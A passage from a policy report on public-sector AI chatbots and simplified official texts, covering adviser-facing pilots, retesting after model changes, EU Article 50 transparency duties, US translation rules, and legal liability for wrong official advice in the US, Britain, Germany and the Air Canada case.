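Caddy is meant particularly for trainees, who previously sent difficult questions straight to a supervisor. In a four-to-six-week pilot at six local offices, supervisors approved 80% of its responses. These experienced advisers decided not to pass on the other 20%, though those responses were not necessarily false. A public chatbot with the same model and sources would have sent them to clients unless another check had stopped them. Supervisors may also have approved some errors, since automation bias affects them as well.

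Response times reportedly fell from ten minutes to four. Stanford's account calls this a 50% drop, although it is 60%. *Frontline services*, a British government page that lists Caddy as live, also reports that a randomised trial found response times halved. Stanford's account does not give the tool's cost. The main continuing requirement is supervisors' time, and some advisers complained about waiting for approval in low-risk cases. Citizens Advice has considered letting experienced advisers approve answers in these cases themselves. It also plans a bank of fully checked answers that would need no supervisor and might eventually go directly to the public.

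Better evidence on whether advisers benefit comes from a randomised trial in the United States. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. The trial involved 125 caseworkers who help people apply for benefits. The researchers showed caseworkers a chatbot's responses to invented client questions based on real cases, and estimate that this improved accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on difficult questions. Two of the researchers work for Nava, the company that developed the chatbot.

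However, advisers do not catch every wrong answer. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance, cites a randomised trial, probably the same one, which found that chatbots can help caseworkers with factual questions when the chatbot is accurate. Accuracy would matter much less if caseworkers could reliably recognise wrong answers.

Advisers also have to want to use the tool. Chen and colleagues followed 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County for 14 weeks. About 65% used the chatbot, asking an average of 14 questions each, or one a week, and use declined over time. Its answers were written at a US tenth- to twelfth-grade reading level, which would be too difficult for many clients. A caseworker can explain them in simpler words, but clients using a public chatbot would have to understand them without help.

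France has also given its tools to staff. DINUM, the state's digital directorate, developed a language model tool called Albert for public employees and announced that volunteer advisers at France Services, local offices that help people with paperwork, would receive it. Its review of 2024 lists "Albert MFS" among eight AI products. These announcements show that the state pursued the project, but not whether the advisers gave more accurate answers or what the tool cost per answer.

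Figures for related French tools measure speed and user satisfaction. DITP (2025), a directorate for public service reform, reports that staff who reply to users' comments have had AI-suggested wording since late 2023. According to *AI and the public administration* (IGAS, IGF and IGA, 2026), a report by three state inspectorates, staff of the Services Publics + programme who search documents with AI now reply in 3 days on average instead of 19, and users are more satisfied. Getting a reply 16 days sooner can make a difference to someone waiting for a benefit. But neither measure shows whether the replies are correct, so experts would still have to score a sample.

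### Testing again when rules or models change

A test result applies to one version of a chatbot at one time. When a rule changes, as New York's minimum wage did, the ideal answers in the test set have to change on the same day. Otherwise, the automated test will mark the old figure as correct and the new one as an error.

The publishing feed that updates GOV.UK Chat's search index could also trigger a retest of every question that depends on a changed page. The developers would have to record which pages each ideal answer comes from, and an expert would have to confirm the new answer.

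Models change as well. GOV.UK Chat first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and now uses Claude, and the Government Digital Service built it so that engineers can switch to newer models. The team behind AVA expects to check it regularly as companies retire old models. A new model can be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. In this invented comparison, both models answer the same 1,000 questions:

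| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but the new model gives wrong answers to 40 questions that the old one answered correctly. The average alone would not reveal these errors. If any of them concern the deadline for appeals, the authority should not switch until the engineers have fixed the fault.

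Answers can vary from day to day even without a known change. In Full Fact's test, one model stopped giving a coherent answer. In March 2026, a minister promised that testing of GOV.UK Chat would continue as the service develops (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

An authority could continue testing without reading 30,000 answers after every update. It could select the ten subjects in which a wrong answer does the most harm, such as appeals, visas and benefit sanctions, and have experts read 300 answers on each. At three minutes per answer, reading all 3,000 would take 150 hours, or about a month of one person's work. If the experts find no errors in the 300 answers on a subject, the error rate for that subject is probably below 1%. They would have to repeat the review after the next major change of model.

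## Who is responsible when official information is wrong

Even a well-tested chatbot or a carefully edited page will sometimes mislead someone. The law then determines whether the authority has to compensate that person for any loss. It also sets some duties in advance, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, having a person check a text, or writing in a form that people with disabilities can use. Most of these rules are older than language models, and they differ widely between countries.

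### Notices on chatbots in the European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers chatbots. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI. The only general exception is when this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, recommends interpreting this exception narrowly. An authority counts as the provider if it develops a chatbot, or has one developed, and runs it under its own name.

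The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced only one paragraph of Article 50, the one on codes of practice. The grace period for providers of older systems to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content ended on 2 December 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what a proper notice looks like. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough. A notice only in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The Commission expects reminders to be necessary when a chatbot deals with vulnerable people, including those with lower literacy, or gives legal or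 financial help. A chatbot that explains benefits could easily meet both conditions.

European rules require a notice that a machine is answering, but not a warning that the answer may be wrong. GOV.UK Chat does warn of errors, but some research participants still did not realise that its answers could be wrong. A chatbot that gave only the required notice would probably leave more people believing that its answers are always right.

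### Published texts: a label or a review

Article 50 separately requires an authority to disclose when it has used AI to generate or alter text that it publishes to inform the public on "matters of public interest". The European Commission counts public administration and services among these matters, so the rule very probably covers a language model's simplified version of a web page about a heating supplement.

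The authority does not need to label the text if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the Commission's standard, the reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or grammar does not count. A language professional who improved the style of a benefits page without knowing the rules would not meet this standard, but an officer who compared the draft with a list of facts from the source text probably would.

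The exception also lapses if someone uses AI to change the substance of the text after the review. Suppose an editor approves a page on Monday and the web team has a model shorten it on Tuesday. The team then has to arrange another review or add a label, even though Monday's version was correct.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants contact details for the responsible person or organisation to be easy to find. Readers would then at least know where to report an error.

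An authority can avoid the review by labelling a page as written by AI. A labelled page that gives the wrong income limit still complies with this part of Article 50. The label offers little protection to people who cannot read the source text.

The European rule on review covers only published texts, which the Commission defines as texts that a fairly large and indeterminate number of people can access, at once or one after another. The Commission says, for example, that a news summary is not published if a chatbot shows it only to the user who asked for it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer to a citizen about a benefit needs neither a review nor this label, even when nobody reads it before the citizen does.

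Stored answers may be an exception. If a European authority reused answers as America.gov does, the same text could reach many people one after another and might count as published, but neither the Act nor the guidelines settle the question.

| How the text reaches the citizen | Visible notice under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Staff publish a machine draft after an expert has checked the facts, and the authority takes editorial responsibility | None |
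| Staff publish a machine draft after checking only the spelling | Label on the text |
| A chatbot answers one user | Notice that the user is dealing with AI |
| An adviser uses a machine draft to answer a client | None, because the client does not interact with the AI directly |

National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million, but the Act lets each member state decide to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. A successful complaint may get a missing notice added, but it does not compensate someone who lost a benefit because of a wrong answer.

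### Translations in American health care

A US rule for health care goes further than Article 50 because it requires a human check and offers no label as an alternative. It applies to health programmes that receive federal money, among others. As the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* sets out, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

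- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Nearly every notice about eligibility would meet at least one of these conditions. Language help must also be free, and it must be "accurate and timely". Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that when the health department proposed the rule, it cited research in which machine translation made too many errors for practical use. Translation programs have improved since then, but the rule makes no exception for better ones.

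A chatbot that translated critical information instantly could not comply with the rule, because no translator would see the text before the reader did. It is less clear whether the rule covers a chatbot that reads English passages and writes its answer directly in Spanish. An operator could argue that it does not, because there is no finished English answer to translate. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, a legal commentary, also finds that the legal framework does not clearly include or exclude AI.

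If a health plan uses a model to translate its eligibility page into Spanish, the rule requires a qualified translator to check the result. It doesn't require a check when the model rewrites the page in simple English, even though both versions can leave out the same exception.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget governs federal agencies' own use of AI. It requires measures such as testing and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which mainly means AI whose output an agency uses as a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal or similarly significant effects. A program that decides applications for a benefit fits this definition. A chatbot that explains who may apply can also leave people without the benefit, by wrongly telling them not to apply, but it probably does not fit the definition because the citizen acts on the answer.

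### Charles Richmond's annuity

The leading American case on wrong official advice began with an outdated form. Charles Richmond, a former navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a disability annuity and drove a school bus part-time. He could keep the annuity only if he earned less than 80% of the current pay for his old job. Until 1982, people lost the annuity after exceeding this limit two years in a row, but Congress then reduced the period to one year.

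In 1986, Richmond had the chance to work overtime and asked a navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist described the old two-year rule and gave him a form containing it from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency that paid the annuity. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, about $7,400 more than his average for the previous four years. The bad advice cost him six months of payments worth $3,993, more than half of his additional earnings.

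In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Richmond argued that the government was estopped from refusing to pay him. Estoppel is a legal doctrine that stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected his argument because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if a law authorises the payment, and the law excluded Richmond. If officials' mistakes could create a right to payment, officials could in effect spend money that Congress had not approved.

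The court also feared endless lawsuits over real and imagined misinformation, which might lead agencies to give the public less free information. Richmond could not sue for damages instead, because the law that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' wrongs excludes misrepresentation claims. Two of the nine justices dissented.

The same reasoning would apply if America.gov gave a user an outdated income limit, though the user would have a saved conversation instead of a form. OPM has relied on the ruling to refuse an annual leave claim from someone who, like Richmond, had followed mistaken official advice.

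People can also lose benefits they would have qualified for. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), which the majority cited, a Social Security employee wrongly told a woman that she was not eligible for a benefit, so she did not apply in writing until later. The court refused to award her the payments she had missed. Her loss is harder to justify because Congress had intended people like her to receive the money. Chatbots can easily cause the same kind of loss.

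The *Richmond* ruling concerns payments from the Treasury. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed in another kind of case, such as when an agency wants to penalise someone for following its advice. Tax law already requires the tax agency to cancel a penalty caused by its own wrong written advice, but only if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and gave accurate information. It would be risky to assume that a question typed to a chatbot meets this requirement, even though it looks similar to a written request.

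### Britain and Germany

British law can protect a "legitimate expectation", which arises when an authority makes a promise or statement that it would be unfair to let it abandon. In the 1990 tax case *MFK Underwriting*, the court required the statement to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The taxpayer must also have disclosed all the relevant facts. A short question to a chatbot often omits some of them. Someone who asks about giving a house to a sister may not mention that they rented it out for years.

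Even a clear statement cannot normally oblige a British authority to do what an Act of Parliament forbids. If a chatbot wrongly tells a claimant whose income is over the legal limit that they qualify for a benefit, they will therefore still not get it. Courts have also been reluctant to make authorities pay damages for careless advice about public services. A complaint is often more practical. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can recommend compensation for poor administration, and departments usually follow its recommendations, although they do not have to.

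Germany gives citizens stronger rights. Under section 839 of the Civil Code and Article 34 of the constitution, the state is liable for damage when an official negligently breaches a duty owed to the citizen. The courts count giving correct, clear and complete information as one of these duties. Someone who gave up a job because of wrong advice about a benefit could therefore claim the lost wages, even if the law rules out the benefit itself.

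When a chatbot gives wrong information, no official wrote it, so the claimant would probably have to show that officials were negligent in testing or supervising the system, or in deciding to release it. Published error rates would give the claimant useful evidence, but an authority that had never measured its error rates might look more careless. German courts have not yet decided how much testing is enough.

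For social benefits, the German courts have developed another remedy, the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*, which does not require negligence. If an agency breaches its duty to advise and someone loses a benefit as a result, the agency must put the person in the position they would have been in with correct advice. It can treat a late application as if it had arrived on time, but it cannot pay a benefit to someone who never met the conditions. The woman in *Schweiker v. Hansen* would have had a good case in Germany, but Richmond would not have got his annuity this way. The courts developed the remedy mainly for advice from staff, so it is uncertain whether it covers chatbot answers.

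Under German law, a citizen usually has one month to challenge an official decision, but the period is generally a year if the instructions on how to do so are missing or wrong. This rule protects someone whose decision letter contains the wrong deadline. It is less certain to help if the letter is correct and the mistake is in a separate simplified page or a chat.

These remedies lead to different results for a person who was wrongly told that they qualified and a person who qualified but applied late because they were given the wrong deadline.

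| | Never qualified | Qualified but applied late |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal benefits | No payment under *Richmond* | Usually no payment for the lost period |
| Britain | No benefit; perhaps compensation after a complaint | Depends on whether the law allows a late claim; perhaps compensation |
| Germany | No benefit; perhaps damages if officials were negligent | The agency may have to treat the application as timely |

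### Air Canada's chatbot

News reports about chatbot errors often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and Air Canada's chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

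Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and rejected it, because a chatbot is just part of the company's website. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. According to Thompson, the chatbot had linked to that page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

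GOV.UK Chat relies on the same kind of link when it encourages users to verify its answers. If a court applied the tribunal's reasoning to a public authority, the link would be a weak defence. But the tribunal based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with the customer, and a person who asks the state about a benefit is not buying anything. Damages against a company also do not raise the constitutional problem that defeated Richmond's claim.

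The case is a weak precedent in other ways. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The lawyer Barry Sookman notes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) that the airline gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. The airline might have argued that it had tested the chatbot properly and was not negligent. Sookman adds that the chatbot reportedly did not use AI. The decision therefore shows that a company can be liable for an automated answer, but not how much care it must take with a language model that sometimes generates false information.

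### The American recommendations of 2022

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, examined the problem shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Its *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), which draws on a report by Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, notes that agencies generally do not let users rely on automated guidance. The same is true of other guidance, but a chatbot creates a special risk because someone who types in their income and their child's age may wrongly assume that the answer takes both into account.

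The recommendation does not bind agencies and does not propose a general right to rely on chatbots. On reliance, it asks agencies to:

- give users a written record of the conversation, with the date and time
- consider whether following the guidance in good faith should protect a person from penalties, and announce the decision prominently
- tell users prominently, including in the written record, if the agency believes it may depart from the chatbot's answer

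ACUS also advises agencies to keep a public archive of updates to the tool and to offer users a human contact. With the archive and the written record, someone who delayed their Medicare enrolment because of America.gov could show what they had read and when. Under *Richmond*, however, this proof alone would not entitle them to a payment the law excludes.

Protecting users from penalties would cost less than the Supreme Court's warning about lawsuits might suggest. Suppose a tax chatbot gives 15,000 answers, 1% of them lead people to make a mistake, and the usual penalty is $100. Waiving every penalty would cost 15,000 × 0.01 × $100 = $15,000, and the taxpayers would still owe the tax itself. These figures are invented, but an agency could make a real estimate by sampling its chatbot's answers. Waiving penalties would also give the agency a financial reason to correct errors quickly, which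 it lacks if users bear the whole cost.

A reasonable objection is that people could rephrase a question until they got a convenient answer, then save only that one. An agency could reduce this risk by keeping the whole conversation and protecting only people who had described their situation correctly.

### Laws on accessible and simple language

Two EU directives set the main accessibility rules that the Commission's guidelines mention. Directive 2016/2102 covers the websites and apps of public bodies, and Directive 2019/882 covers certain products and services, such as online banking. A chatbot's notice has to meet whatever accessibility standard already applies to the service, and Article 50 adds no new one.

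The law on public websites mostly covers technical access. Authorities must make sure, for example, that text has enough contrast and that people can use a page with a keyboard or a screen reader. The underlying international guidelines, known as WCAG, include a criterion on reading level, but only at their strictest level, which the directive does not make compulsory. So the sentence of about 170 words on the Spanish social security page would not by itself break the rules. Britain has similar regulations from 2018, when it was still an EU member.

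The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly in documents that people need to get benefits or services or to file taxes. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) wants agencies to apply the same standard to chatbots. But citizens cannot sue under the Act, so an agency that ignores it mainly risks criticism.

Germany's Disability Equality Act directs federal authorities to communicate simply with people who have intellectual or psychological disabilities. On request, officials should explain decisions and forms in simple language, and in Easy Language if that is not enough. This duty and the rules for federal websites are among the few legal duties that mention Easy Language by name. An Easy Language explanation does not normally replace the decision, whose official wording remains binding.

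An inaccurate text can satisfy some of these laws on paper:

| Law | What it requires | Does the requirement include accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive on public websites | Websites and apps that people with disabilities can use | No |
| US Plain Writing Act | Clear, concise and well-organised writing | Not expressly |
| German Disability Equality Act | Simple explanations of decisions and forms | In effect, since a false explanation does not explain the decision |
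| US health-care rule on language help | Free help for people with limited English | Yes, expressly |

A simplified page that leaves out the exception for parents with a training grant could still pass an accessibility audit. Its short sentences, strong contrast and large type would help, and the auditors do not compare its content with the benefit rules. These parents would have less useful information than readers of the original page. They could argue that the authority had treated people with disabilities less favourably, but they would have to rely on equality law or the duty to inform correctly, not on the website standard. An authority that measures only compliance with accessibility rules will not notice the omission.

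### What a disclaimer changes

A disclaimer makes little difference in an American benefits claim because the government wins without one. Richmond had no warning against relying on the form, and he still lost. A notice can at least prompt people to seek confirmation before they act, so ACUS wants agencies to state their position openly.

Disclaimers matter more in Britain than in Germany. In Britain, a warning that answers may be wrong qualifies the authority's statement, which makes it harder to argue that the statement created a legitimate expectation. In Germany, an authority generally cannot exclude the state's liability for officials' mistakes by posting a notice, because only a law can do that. The warning may still count against a claimant who ignored it, especially if the answer was obviously doubtful and a telephone call would have settled the matter.

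*Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not settle how far a disclaimer protects a company, because Air Canada apparently did not rely on one, as Sookman observes. If a clear warning had appeared beside the answer, the airline could have argued that Moffatt was unreasonable to trust it. He could have replied that a company should not offer a question-answering service and then blame customers for believing the answers. MyCity's instruction to check every answer and not treat it as legal advice is open to the same objection.

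A disclaimer does not replace a check that the law requires. An American hospital must still have a qualified translator review critical text, even if it adds a note that the translation may contain errors. In the EU, a published text can lawfully be labelled instead of reviewed, but national law still determines who is liable if the text causes a loss.

A specific warning helps more than a general one such as "This service uses AI and may contain errors". For an answer about an appeal, the authority could write: "The deadline in your decision letter is the one that counts. Call us if you cannot find it." This directs people to the binding document and to someone who can read it with them. It would also be fairer to hold users to this warning than to a general one, because they can act on it.
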